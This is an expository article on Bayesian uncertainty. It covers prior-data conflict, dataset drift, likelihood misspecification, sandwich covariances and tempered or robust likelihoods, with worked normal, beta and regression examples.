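# Prior-data conflict and dataset drift in Bayesian uncertainty, and the use of tempered and robust likelihoods against them

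## How a prior and a likelihood produce a statement of uncertainty

Bayesian inference treats an unknown quantity as having a probability distribution over its possible values and revises that distribution as data arrive. The spread of the revised distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is. Scientists use the method to estimate physical constants and drug effects, and machine-learning researchers apply it to neural networks.

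That measure can be badly wrong. It depends on a starting distribution, on a model of how the data arise, and on future data resembling past data, and in practice each of these can fail. Researchers have developed two main kinds of repair. Tempering reduces the weight of the evidence in the data by a fixed factor. The other kind replaces the model of the data with one in which a few odd observations have only a limited effect.

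### Bayes' rule and a normal example

The analyst starts with a parameter θ, the unknown quantity, and writes down two things. The prior, p(θ), is a probability distribution over θ before the data are in. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed data y for each possible value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over θ after the data:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y)

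The denominator p(y) is the average of the likelihood over the prior. It does not depend on θ, so it only scales the posterior to a total probability of one, and the product of the prior and the likelihood alone determines the posterior's shape.

The simplest useful case has an unknown mean θ, a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and n independent observations y₁, …, yₙ, each normal with mean θ and variance 1. Leaving out constants, prior times likelihood is

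exp(−θ²/2) × exp(−Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/2)

Write ȳ for the average of the observations. Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in θ gives an exponent of −½[(n + 1)θ² − 2nȳθ] plus a constant, and completing the square turns this into

−½ (n + 1) (θ − nȳ/(n + 1))² + constant

This is the exponent of a normal distribution with mean nȳ/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1).

Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, carries out the same steps for any prior mean μ₀, prior variance σ₀² and noise variance σ². The result is easiest to read in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance:

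posterior precision = 1/σ₀² + n/σ²

posterior mean = (μ₀/σ₀² + nȳ/σ²) / (posterior precision)

The posterior precision is therefore the prior precision plus 1/σ² for each observation. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the data mean, weighted by their precisions. When all variances equal 1, the prior has the same effect as one extra observation with the value 0.

With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and normal observations of variance 1, a single observation of 2 gives a posterior mean of 1, halfway between the prior mean and the observation, and a posterior variance of 0.5. Four observations averaging 1.5 give a posterior mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.2. Processing the four one at a time, with each posterior serving as the prior for the next observation, gives the same result. The pull toward the prior mean, here from 1.5 to 1.2, is called shrinkage. It weakens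 as data accumulate because the prior's share of the weight is 1/(n + 1) after n observations. A wider prior also weakens it: with one observation and a prior variance of 10, the data would get 10/11 of the weight instead of half.

A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of the posterior probability. For the normal posterior, the central 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Four observations averaging 1.5 give 1.2 ± 0.88, or roughly 0.32 to 2.08. With an infinitely wide prior, the posterior would have mean 1.5 and variance ¼, and the interval would be 0.52 to 2.48, the same as the classical confidence interval. The prior therefore moves the interval toward 0 and makes it about a tenth narrower.

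### Uncertainty about the mean and noise in the outcomes

Often the analyst wants to forecast the next observation, and θ is only a means to that end. The predictive distribution does this by averaging the likelihood for a new observation over the distribution of θ. Averaging over the prior gives the prior predictive distribution, and averaging over the posterior gives the posterior predictive. In the normal example the variances add, and the predictive variance after n observations is

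1 + 1/(n + 1)

In the predictive variance 1 + 1/(n + 1), the 1 is noise in the outcomes and the 1/(n + 1) is uncertainty about θ. The variance is 2 before any data, 1.2 after four observations and 1.01 after 99. After four observations, a 95% interval for the next one runs from about −0.95 to 3.35, much wider than the interval for θ. Plugging in a single best estimate of θ would give a variance of 1 throughout and intervals that are slightly too narrow.

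Machine-learning authors call the noise part data uncertainty or aleatoric uncertainty, and the parameter part model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the noise part with a person measuring a table with a ruler. The readings differ because the markings never line up perfectly with the edge, and taking more readings does not make any one of them less noisy. More readings can still reduce uncertainty about the table's length if the errors behave as the analyst assumes, and the shrinking 1/(n + 1) expresses this reduction.

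*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot in general be defined as the part that more data would remove, although textbooks often define it that way. In its counterexample, the input is either 0 or 1, and J is the result of a hidden fair coin flip. At input 0 the label is another coin flip, unrelated to J, and at input 1 the label equals J. If all the training data are at input 0, even a million examples leave the label at input 1 as uncertain as it was at the start, although one example at input 1 would reveal J. If one training input in a thousand is 1, a sample of 500 still contains no such input about 61% of the time. The 1/(n + 1) decline depends on every observation carrying information about the quantity being predicted, and in larger models many observations do not.

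### Coverage and calibration

A credible interval describes one dataset. Whether such intervals deserve trust is a question about many datasets, and the usual measure is coverage: how often, over repeated datasets, the interval contains the true value. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, point out that a Bayesian interval generally cannot have the same coverage at every true value. They use the same normal example with a single observation and an 80% interval, and find coverage above 80% where the prior density is high and below it where the density is low. The exact coverage of the 95% interval follows from the update formula:

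| True mean | 1 observation | 9 observations | 99 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| 1 | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 78% | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 41% | 86% | 94% |

Harris and Breheny prove that if the likelihood is correct, a 95% credible interval has exactly 95% coverage on average over true values drawn from the prior. The proof only changes the order of averaging. Drawing θ from the prior and then y from the likelihood gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing y from the prior predictive distribution and then θ from the posterior. In the second order, the interval contains 95% of the posterior probability for every y, by definition, so its average coverage is also 95%.

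The guarantee therefore holds only when the prior matches the process that generates the parameters, a restriction that *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) makes explicit. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) tried priors with half and with double the variance of the true parameters, and found that the wider prior did less damage and tended to be conservative. The normal example shows the same asymmetry. With one observation, average coverage falls to 89% when the variance of the true means is twice that of the prior (2 against 1), and rises to 98% when it is half that of the prior.

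Simulation-based calibration checking, described in *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026), also uses the identity behind the proof, in this case to test software. It draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, fits the model, and checks whether the original parameter looks like a draw from the fitted posterior. A failure exposes an error in the computation, but a pass gives no information about real data because the simulated data follow the prior and the likelihood by construction.

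The corresponding idea for predictions is calibration, which means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns its top answer a probability of 0.7 on each of ten inputs. The classifier is calibrated at that level if seven of the ten answers are right and miscalibrated if only four are. In the normal example, the 95% predictive interval is calibrated if about 95 in 100 new observations fall inside it. Calibration is easier to check in practice than coverage of a parameter, because an analyst can count outcomes but almost never learns the true θ outside a simulation.

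Developers of AI systems use confidence estimates, Bayesian and otherwise, to decide whether a system should answer, abstain, defer or escalate, as *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) puts it. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tests whether a language model's uncertain medication predictions can go to a specialist for review, and *READY or Not* (2026) cites planning systems that ask a person for help when their uncertainty is high. A rule such as "hand over every case below 0.9" gives the intended error rate only if the confidence estimates are calibrated on the cases the system meets.

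### What the reported uncertainty takes for granted

The 95% in a credible or predictive interval is conditional on three assumptions: the prior is sensible, the likelihood describes the process behind the data, and future data come from that same process. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) argues that the first two are almost never literally true. A prior over a continuous parameter amounts to infinitely many probability statements, more than anyone could specify carefully, and large modern observational datasets are hard to model correctly. Analysts use approximations and hope that these do not determine the answer.

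A prior is sensible if it puts reasonable probability near the true value. Prior-data conflict occurs when the prior puts nearly all its mass on values of θ that the data make implausible, as when the prior above is combined with observations clustered around 10.

A likelihood describes the process if, for some value of θ, it is the distribution that generated the data, and it is misspecified if no such value exists. Jewson considers misspecification the more troublesome of the two failures in models with a fixed number of parameters, because the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows and the effect of a wrong likelihood generally does not.

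The assumption about future data matters only when the analyst uses the posterior to predict, so a model can satisfy the other two assumptions and still predict poorly. Suppose 99 observations have given a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, and the true mean then moves to 2. The 95% predictive interval, about −0.97 to 2.97, now contains only 83% of new observations. The posterior does not reflect the change because all 99 observations were made before it.

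Dataset drift, or distribution shift, is any difference between the distributions of the training data and the deployment data. For a model that predicts an output y from an input x, the joint distribution is the product of p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y | x), how outputs depend on inputs. The main kinds of drift differ in which of these two factors changes.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then runs at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. In concept drift, p(y | x) itself changes, so the same input calls for a different output. For example, a house with the same floor area and address may sell for much less after interest rates rise. Some papers,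 including the safety-assurance paper, use the term only when p(x) stays fixed. In those cases, the distribution of inputs doesn't change, so only new outcomes can reveal the drift.

Many surveys, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), also include label shift, in which the frequency of each output changes but p(x | y), the distribution of inputs for a given output, does not. The standard example is a disease outbreak. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of people with an infection and 10% of people without it. When 1% of the population has the infection, Bayes' rule gives a person with the symptom a 7.5% chance of having it. When 20% of the population has it, the chance is 67%, even though the symptom rates in the two groups have not changed.

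Terminology varies between fields. Researchers who study data streams tend to use "concept drift" for every kind of change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) does so, and divides it into "real" drift, where p(y | x) changes, and "virtual" drift, which is covariate shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a 2012 attempt by Moreno-Torres and colleagues to standardise the vocabulary, with "dataset shift" as the umbrella term for covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. Prior probability shift is another name for label shift. The "prior" in it is the frequency of each class in the population, not a prior over parameters.

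## Why the posterior does not widen when prior and data disagree

In the standard textbook models, the posterior is exactly as narrow when the prior and data conflict as when they agree, even though the analyst does not know which of the two to trust.

Suppose a normal prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and a single observation has noise variance 1. If the observation is 10, the posterior has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.71, and its 95% interval runs from 3.61 to 6.39. If the observation is 0, the interval has the same width, running from −1.39 to 1.39. The first interval is also oddly placed, since its center is five standard deviations from both the prior mean and the observation. Gelman uses the same numbers in *It's not "prior-data conflict"* and remarks that the result "just pops out with no red flags".

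The algebra shows why. For one observation y, prior times likelihood is proportional to

exp(−(θ − y/2)²) × exp(−y²/4)

The observation shifts the centre of the first factor but does not change its width. Only the second factor measures the disagreement. It equals 1 when y = 0 and e⁻²⁵, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, when y = 10. Bayes' rule then divides by p(y), which contains the same factor, so the evidence of conflict cancels. Conflict p-values, such as those that the software package *bayprior* (2026) computes, recover this evidence by measuring how unusual the data are under the prior predictive distribution.

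*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes prior-data conflict from a wrong likelihood, under which the data are surprising at every parameter value. In a prior-data conflict, some parameter values explain the data well but have little or no prior mass. More data can repair the conflict if those values have at least some prior mass.

### How much data the repair takes

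Suppose the true value and the sample mean are both 10. After n observations, the posterior mean is 10/(n + 1) below the true value, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1). The true value is therefore 10/√(n + 1) standard deviations from the posterior mean.

| Observations | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Distance to 10, in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.61 to 6.39 | 7.07 |
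| 4 | 8.00 | 7.12 to 8.88 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 8.38 to 9.62 | 3.16 |
| 26 | 9.63 | 9.25 to 10.01 | 1.92 |
| 99 | 9.90 | 9.70 to 10.10 | 1.00 |

The interval narrows steadily but does not include the true value, 10, until n = 26. The number of observations needed to include the true value grows with the square of its distance from the prior mean. A true value 5 prior standard deviations away needs 6 observations, and one 20 away needs 104.

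Because real sample means scatter around the true value, the interval does not reliably include that value at n = 26. Over repeated datasets with a true value of 10, the interval's coverage is only about 51% at n = 26. It reaches 83% at n = 99 and 94% at n = 1,000.

### Proportions and regression coefficients

The usual prior for an unknown probability is a beta distribution with mean m and strength s, where s acts as a number of imaginary earlier trials. After k successes in n trials, the posterior is another beta distribution with mean (sm + k)/(s + n) and strength s + n. Its variance is mean × (1 − mean)/(strength + 1).

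Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Bayesian Linear Regression*, start from a prior with mean 0.25 and strength 5, so its variance is 1/32. Ten successes in ten trials contradict this prior about as strongly as ten trials can. The posterior mean rises to 0.75, but the variance falls to 3/256, little more than a third of the prior variance. The variance can rise when the mean moves toward one half, but this is a property of proportions, not a response to conflict. If the prior mean is already one half, the variance falls however extreme the data are.

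*Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (Walter, Aslett and Coolen, 2016) gives an engineering example. An analyst expects a component to work with probability 0.75, gives that prior the weight of 8 observations, and tests 16 components. The posterior mean is 0.75 if 12 work and 0.25 if none do. The standard deviation is 0.087 in both cases, which gives "a false sense of certainty" in the second.

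These models all use conjugate priors, so the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. Walter (2015), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference with Sets of Conjugate Priors*, derives the general update for such priors. The posterior's main parameter is a weighted average of the prior guess and a summary of the data, which does not show how far apart the two were. The posterior's strength is the prior strength s plus the sample size n, whatever the data were.

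Evans and Moshonov suggest testing whether a conflict matters by comparing the answer with the one from a flat prior. For a beta prior with mean 0.2 and strength 25, the most probable value after n trials differs from the flat-prior answer by at most 19/(23 + n), which happens when every trial succeeds. Guaranteeing a difference below 0.05 therefore takes 358 trials.

Linear regression is a partial exception. If the noise variance σ² is known, the variances of the coefficients depend on the inputs and the prior, and the outcomes play no part. If σ² is unknown and the prior variances of the coefficients are proportional to it, Walter and Augustin show that conflict enters through the estimate of σ². With n observations and p coefficients, the posterior expectation of σ² is

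[(2a − 2) × prior expectation + (n − p) × residual variance + p × conflict term] / (2a + n − 2)

where a expresses confidence in the prior for σ². The conflict term is a scaled squared distance between the prior means of the coefficients and their least-squares estimates. A large distance inflates σ², and σ² multiplies the variance of every coefficient.

In an example with two coefficients and ten observations, the inputs are uncorrelated, the squares of each input sum to 10, a = 3, and the prior expectation of σ² and the residual variance are both 1. If the least-squares estimates match the prior means, each coefficient has a posterior standard deviation of 0.28. If one estimate lies 5 away from its prior mean, both standard deviations rise to 0.47, even though the other estimate still matches its prior mean. The estimate of σ² also rises from 0.86 to 2.48, so the model attributes the conflict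 to noisier outcomes although the scatter around the fitted line has not changed.

### Sets of priors

Walter and Augustin think this blunt reaction is probably the most that a single prior can offer. This holds for the conjugate regression priors they study, but not for all priors. *Large Sample Inference with Dynamic Information Borrowing* (2025) notes that a heavy-tailed prior, such as a t distribution, loses its influence when normally distributed data lie far from it.

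They propose replacing the single prior with a set of priors. The analyst states ranges for the prior mean and strength, updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule, and reports the range of answers. In the normal example, the strength is one divided by the prior variance. The table below uses prior means from −0.5 to 0.5 and strengths from 0.5 to 2.

| Single observation | Lowest posterior mean | Highest posterior mean | Range |
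|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 3.50 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 3.83 |

Walter's general formula for the range has two parts:

s₂(m₂ − m₁)/(s₂ + n) + D × n(s₂ − s₁)/((s₁ + n)(s₂ + n))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the smallest and largest prior means, s₁ and s₂ the smallest and largest strengths, and D the distance from the sample mean to the nearest prior mean in the set. The strength has to vary, because with a single strength the second part of the formula vanishes and the range is the same for every dataset of a given size. An earlier proposal by Quaeghebeur and de Cooman had this defect.

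In the component example, Walter and colleagues use prior means from 0.7 to 0.8 and prior strengths from 1 to 8. When 12 of 16 components work, the posterior means range from 0.73 to 0.77. When none work, they range from 0.04 to 0.27, an interval almost seven times as wide.

A wide range is a warning but does not restore coverage. Each posterior in the set still has its ordinary width. For the observation of 10, the 95% intervals of all the posteriors together span 1.87 to 8.43, which excludes both the prior mean of 0 and the observation.

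*On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* (Walter, Augustin and Coolen, 2011) points out other faults in the rectangular set of means and strengths. The extra range appears as soon as the observed proportion falls outside the prior interval, even after very few trials. A single trial has a proportion of 0 or 1, so almost any first result counts as a conflict. Seven successes in ten trials count as a conflict with a prior mean of 0.6, which the paper calls "somewhat picky". *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) presents a boat-shaped set that also gives a narrower range when data and prior agree closely.

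An analyst could instead put a probability distribution over the priors in the set. Walter objects in a 2013 thesis that averaging over this distribution produces a single precise prior, and so a single precise posterior, which hides the analyst's doubt about the prior. This is a fair objection about reporting, but the averaged prior could still be sensitive to conflict, because a mixture of normal priors with different variances has heavier tails than a normal distribution. Using a set also has a drawback, because a range of answers may not settle a decision. Walter, following the statistician Peter Walley, prefers open indecision to a precise answer that rests on arbitrary modelling choices.

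### Where conflict does the most damage

Conflict matters most when data are scarce, which is also a common reason for choosing an informative prior. A very narrow prior can also make the conflict harder to see. If the prior variance in the normal example is 0.01, an observation of 10 gives a posterior mean of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) also describes how the posterior barely responds to changes in the data when the prior is strong enough.

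A large dataset can still contain little information about some parameters. In a hierarchical model, each group, such as a hospital, has its own parameter, drawn from a common distribution with an unknown spread. A thousand patients in five hospitals provide only five hospitals' worth of evidence about how much hospitals differ. The prior on the spread therefore keeps much of its influence, and a conflict between that prior and the data affects the estimate for every hospital.

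Evans and Moshonov show that the layers of a hierarchical prior need separate checks. In their example the parameters have a normal distribution with a fixed centre and an unknown spread. Their check can find a conflict only with the prior on the spread, never with the normal distribution, because a large enough spread makes any set of values unsurprising.

Data can also be unevenly informative within a single regression. Walter and Augustin write the posterior mean of the coefficients as a matrix-weighted average of the prior mean and the least-squares estimate, so each coefficient direction gets its own weight. Suppose two coefficients have normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 1, and both least-squares estimates are 10. The first input varies a lot (its squares sum to 100), and the second hardly varies (its squares sum to 0.1). The posterior means are then 9.90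 and 0.91, and the 95% interval for the second coefficient runs from −0.96 to 2.78. Further data that vary only in the first input would not change this interval.

In a linear model with 1,000 coefficients and 100 observations, the data contain no information about at least 900 independent directions. In those directions the posterior equals the prior, and no check on the observations can show that the prior is wrong there.

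### A clash between two models

Gelman objects to the term "prior-data conflict" because data can contradict a prior only through a model that connects them to the parameter. The prior is also a model, connecting earlier experience to the parameter, so in his view the conflict is between a prior model and a data model.

Gelman's example is the "Mississippi miracle", a striking rise in fourth-grade reading scores in Mississippi after a change in education policy. The sceptical prior comes from a history of large gains in education that later turned out to be artefacts of selection or data manipulation. This prior is relevant only if Mississippi's policy resembles a random draw from the policies behind those gains. The scores support a large effect only if they are unbiased measurements of something that would otherwise have stayed roughly stable. Part of the dispute is about how many pupils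 repeated a grade, which affects which children sat the test. Either the prior or the model of the data could be wrong, and the size of the disagreement does not show which.

The normal example has the same ambiguity. An observation of 10 may mean that θ is near 10 and the prior was badly chosen, or that θ is near 0 and the instrument misread. Evans and Moshonov's procedure checks the likelihood first and the prior only if the likelihood passes, but one observation with an unknown mean leaves no information for checking the likelihood. Twenty-six observations clustered around 10 would rule out a single misreading but not an instrument that always reads 10 too high. With such an instrument, the posterior would settle near 10 and keep narrowing even though θ was 0. More data can therefore be relied on to resolve a conflict only if the data model is right.

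### Sensitivity to the choice of prior

Al Labadi and Evans (2017) show in *Optimal Robustness Results for Relative Belief Inferences* that a common defence of a prior, that another reasonable one would have given much the same answer, is reliable when prior and data agree but can fail when they do not. They mix a small share ε of another distribution Q into the prior and track how the inferences change. The key quantity is the probability of the data under Q divided by their probability under the original prior. In the worst case, Q puts all its probability on the parameter value that fits the data best.

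In the normal example, the prior has mean 0.5 and variance 1, and there are 20 observations. The worst-case ratio is 4.71 when the sample mean is 0.26 and 2,097 when it is 4.09. A Q concentrated on the best-fitting value is an extreme choice, but the contrast remains when Q must be a normal distribution, where the maximum ratios are about 1.05 and 469. In a second example, the prior for a proportion has mean 0.2 and strength 25. The worst-case ratio is 1.42 after 3 successes in 20 trials and 46,396 after 17 successes.

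These ratios determine how much of the posterior comes from Q. When ε is 1%, the worst-case Q contributes about 5% of the posterior in the normal example without conflict and 95% in the example with conflict.

Al Labadi and Evans study inferences that compare posterior with prior probability, and prove that these are optimally robust to the prior in a specific sense. Because even these inferences can fail when the prior and data conflict, Al Labadi and Evans conclude that the problem affects Bayesian inference generally. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) repeats the warning in an application to particle physics.

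The single observation of 10 is a more extreme case. Adding to the prior a normal component with mean 0, variance 100 and a weight of one in a million moves the posterior mean from 5 to 9.9, because almost all of the posterior then comes from that component.

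## What the posterior does when the likelihood is wrong

When the likelihood is misspecified, the posterior still concentrates as data accumulate, but around the best-fitting parameter value, even if that value fits poorly.

### The best-fitting parameter

Write p₀ for the true density of an observation Y and p(Y | θ) for the density under the model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model at θ is

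KL(θ) = E[log p₀(Y) − log p(Y | θ)]

where E is the average over the true process. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best-fitting parameter θ* is the value that makes it smallest. The term log p₀(Y) does not involve θ, so θ* is also the value with the highest average log-likelihood.

After n independent observations, the posterior odds of some other value θ against θ* are roughly

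prior odds × exp(−n × [KL(θ) − KL(θ*)])

If the KL divergence for θ is 0.1 nats per observation larger than for θ*, 100 observations cut the odds of θ against θ* by a factor of about 22,000. Only the difference between the two divergences matters, so the posterior can be very narrow even when KL(θ*) is large. Evidence of prior-data conflict cancels out of the posterior in much the same way.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates the effect with a model that allows only two coins, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and one with 0.8. Suppose the two are equally probable beforehand and 100 tosses give 60 heads. The odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are then 4 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. Yet a 0.8 coin would give 60 heads or fewer in under one in 100,000 such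 samples.

If the real coin is fair, 0.2 and 0.8 fit equally badly and there is no single θ*. A result of 55 heads in 100 tosses gives odds of about a million to one for 0.8, and 45 heads gives the same odds for 0.2. About 37% of such samples from a fair coin are at least that uneven.

### The variance of the posterior and the variance of the estimate

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem states that, when the model is correct, the posterior is approximately normal in large samples and its credible intervals have their nominal coverage. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the normal approximation to wrong models in 2012, but the coverage guarantee does not carry over.

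*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the conditions. The best-fitting parameter value must be unique and lie in the interior of the parameter space. Near that value, the log-likelihood must be close to quadratic, and the prior density must be continuous there. The posterior must also concentrate around that value, which can fail, as a regression experiment below shows.

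Two quantities determine the widths. The score is the derivative of log p(Y | θ) with respect to θ, taken at θ*. It shows which way, and how strongly, one observation pulls the estimate. Define

H = −E[second derivative of log p(Y | θ) at θ*]

J = E[score × scoreᵀ]

With one parameter, H and J are numbers, and J is the variance of the score. With several, they are matrices, H⁻¹ is the matrix inverse and ᵀ marks the transpose. H measures how sharply the average log-likelihood bends at its peak, and J measures how much the pull varies from one observation to the next. Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed data most probable. In large samples:

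posterior covariance ≈ H⁻¹ / n

sampling covariance of θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n

The posterior formula depends only on the curvature of the log-likelihood. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is about −n(θ − θ̂)²H/2 plus a constant, and exponentiating that gives a normal density with variance 1/(nH). The sampling formula describes how θ̂ would vary over repeated datasets. The difference θ̂ − θ* is approximately H⁻¹ times the average score, which has covariance J/n, so the covariance of θ̂ is approximately H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n. This is called the sandwich covariance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹.

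If the model is correct, H equals J and the two formulas agree. Otherwise they generally differ, and the difference can be detected from the data only through J, which the posterior covariance omits. Notation varies across this literature. Bochkina writes D for H and V for J, while *Variational bagging* (2025) writes V for H and D for J.

### An interval of the wrong width

Suppose an analyst has 100 observations whose true standard deviation is 2, and fits a normal model with unknown mean θ and variance fixed at 1. The prior is wide enough to ignore. The log-likelihood of one observation is −(y − θ)²/2 plus a constant. Its second derivative is −1, so H = 1. The score is y − θ, which has a true variance of 4, so J = 4.

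The posterior standard deviation is therefore √(1/100) = 0.1, and the 95% interval is the sample mean ± 0.196. The sample mean's actual standard deviation is √(4/100) = 0.2, so the interval contains the true mean only when the sample mean is within 0.196, or 0.98 actual standard deviations, of it. This happens about 67% of the time. With 10,000 observations, the interval is a tenth as wide but its coverage is still about 67%, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate. The 95% predictive intervals also contain new observations only about 67% of the time.

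The error can go in either direction, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes for a wider class of models. The reported interval in the same example is always ± 0.196:

| True standard deviation | Half-width needed for 95% coverage | Actual coverage of the reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.196 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 0.294 | 81% |
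| 2 | 0.392 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.588 | 49% |

In *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, Nachman and Thaler (2026) run the same model on data with a standard deviation of 1.3 and find that a nominal 68% interval covers the truth about 56% of the time. In general, coverage can be arbitrarily far from the nominal level (*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, 2020).

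### An interval around the wrong value

In the variance example the interval is in the right place because the best-fitting parameter is still the true mean, but a wrong likelihood can also shift the interval. Suppose 95% of observations are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 5% come from a faulty instrument and centre on 10. The best-fitting mean of the unit-variance model is then 0.5. With 1,000 observations the posterior interval is roughly 0.5 ± 0.06. The sandwich formula widens it to 0.5 ± 0.15, which has the correct 95% coverage for 0.5 but almost never includes 0.

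The value 0.5 is correct if the analyst wants the average of all readings, including faulty ones, but wrong if the analyst wants the quantity the instrument was supposed to measure. Grünwald and van Ommen similarly note, in the supplementary material to a later version of their paper, that the best-fitting normal regression gives the best predictions under squared error, but another line may give a smaller average absolute error because the mean and median of the outcome can differ.

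Nachman and Thaler simulate particle collisions with a strong coupling constant of 0.16, then estimate the constant with a model that fixes two other simulation settings at the wrong values. The median estimate is about 0.156. As events accumulate, the standard interval keeps narrowing around that figure, and sandwich intervals would too.

Correcting the posterior's width and correcting its centre require different methods. Replacing the posterior covariance with the sandwich covariance corrects the width but does not move the centre. Tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power w, also changes the width. In the variance example, w = 1/4 gives exactly the right interval, as if there were 25 observations. Tempering does not help with the faulty instrument, because a fixed power multiplies every difference in divergence by the same factor and so leaves θ* unchanged.

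Jewson points out that a single power also cannot correct the widths of several intervals at once. If the same model had a second mean whose observations did have variance 1, w = 1/4 would double the already correct width of its interval.

Moving the centre requires a better model or a different loss function, such as a robust likelihood that limits the influence of odd observations. The width still needs a separate correction, because the posterior from a new loss has the same covariance problem. Nachman and Thaler instead divide the log-likelihood ratio by a measure of how badly the model fits. Their interval stops narrowing once the misfit becomes detectable, and in the coupling example it continues to include 0.16, although its centre stays at 0.156. They warn that a large enough bias could still put the true value outside the interval.

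### A regression that gets worse with more data

Both harms arise when the posterior concentrates around θ*. Grünwald and van Ommen built a simple regression problem in which it fails to do so over a long range of sample sizes.

In the simplest version, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, the input X is uniform between −1 and 1 and the outcome Y is pure noise with mean 0 and variance σ₀². On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The analyst fits polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, assuming normal noise with the same unknown variance at every input, and uses standard priors on the coefficients and variance and a prior over the degree that favours simple models.

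The only false assumption is that the noise variance is constant. The correct curve, Y = 0, belongs to the simplest polynomial model, which has substantial prior probability. The best-fitting parameter has all coefficients at zero and a noise variance of σ₀²/2. The points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the correct curve, and Grünwald and van Ommen call them "in-liers" rather than outliers.

Even with a single covariate, these points halve the estimated noise variance but contribute nothing to the slope estimate. The sandwich variance of the slope is twice its posterior variance, so a 95% interval covers the true slope about 83% of the time in large samples.

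With 50 available degrees, the damage is much worse. As n grows, the posterior shifts to polynomials of higher degree. After 100 observations, about 50 of them at (0, 0), the average fitted curve swings far from zero. Deleting the points at (0, 0) restores a good fit, leaving the standard posterior with half the data and a correct model. Keeping every point and tempering the likelihood with a power of about 0.4, learned from the data, also works.

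The main experiments replace the polynomials with 50 independent, normally distributed covariates, of which only the first four affect the outcome, each with a coefficient of 0.1. When the model is correct, the noise variance is 1/40 for every point. When the model is wrong, half the points on average are at the origin and the rest have noise variance 1/20, so the overall variance is still 1/40. Grünwald and van Ommen measured the squared prediction error, the size of the most probable model, and the ratio of the actual prediction error to the error the posterior predicted, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

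Standard Bayes did very well on all three measures with the correct model and badly on all three with the wrong one. With the wrong model, its squared error, averaged over roughly the first 100 observations, was about three times that of the best-fitting parameter, and it was overconfident about its predictions. It recovered only at very large sample sizes.

Doubling the number of covariates to 100 made no visible difference when the model was correct, but it delayed the recovery considerably when the model was wrong. SafeBayes, which learned the power, needed about twice as many observations with the wrong model as with the correct one. One would expect this when half the points carry almost no information.

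A single regression with all 50 coefficients, which involves no averaging over models of different sizes, also failed and then slowly recovered. AIC, BIC and cross-validation, three common ways of choosing a model, had severe problems on the same data.

### Why bad curves can predict well together

The posterior predictive distribution need not resemble any of the models it averages. Each polynomial in the experiment has the same noise variance at every input. But if many wiggly curves all pass near (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere, the predictive distribution is narrow at X = 0 and wider away from it, as the real data are.

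Grünwald and van Ommen plot the predictive variance after 50 observations, and at X = 0 it is far below σ₀²/2. This narrow prediction has a very high likelihood on the half of the points at X = 0, which outweighs the poorer predictions on the other half. The average therefore has a higher log-likelihood than the best single curve, even though its central prediction is wrong at most inputs. They call this hypercompression.

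This is consistent with the usual link between likelihood and squared error. For a single normal regression with variance σ², the expected negative log-likelihood is the expected squared error divided by 2σ², plus ½ log(2πσ²). A curve with a high expected log-likelihood for its variance therefore has a small squared error. The formula does not apply to an average of curves.

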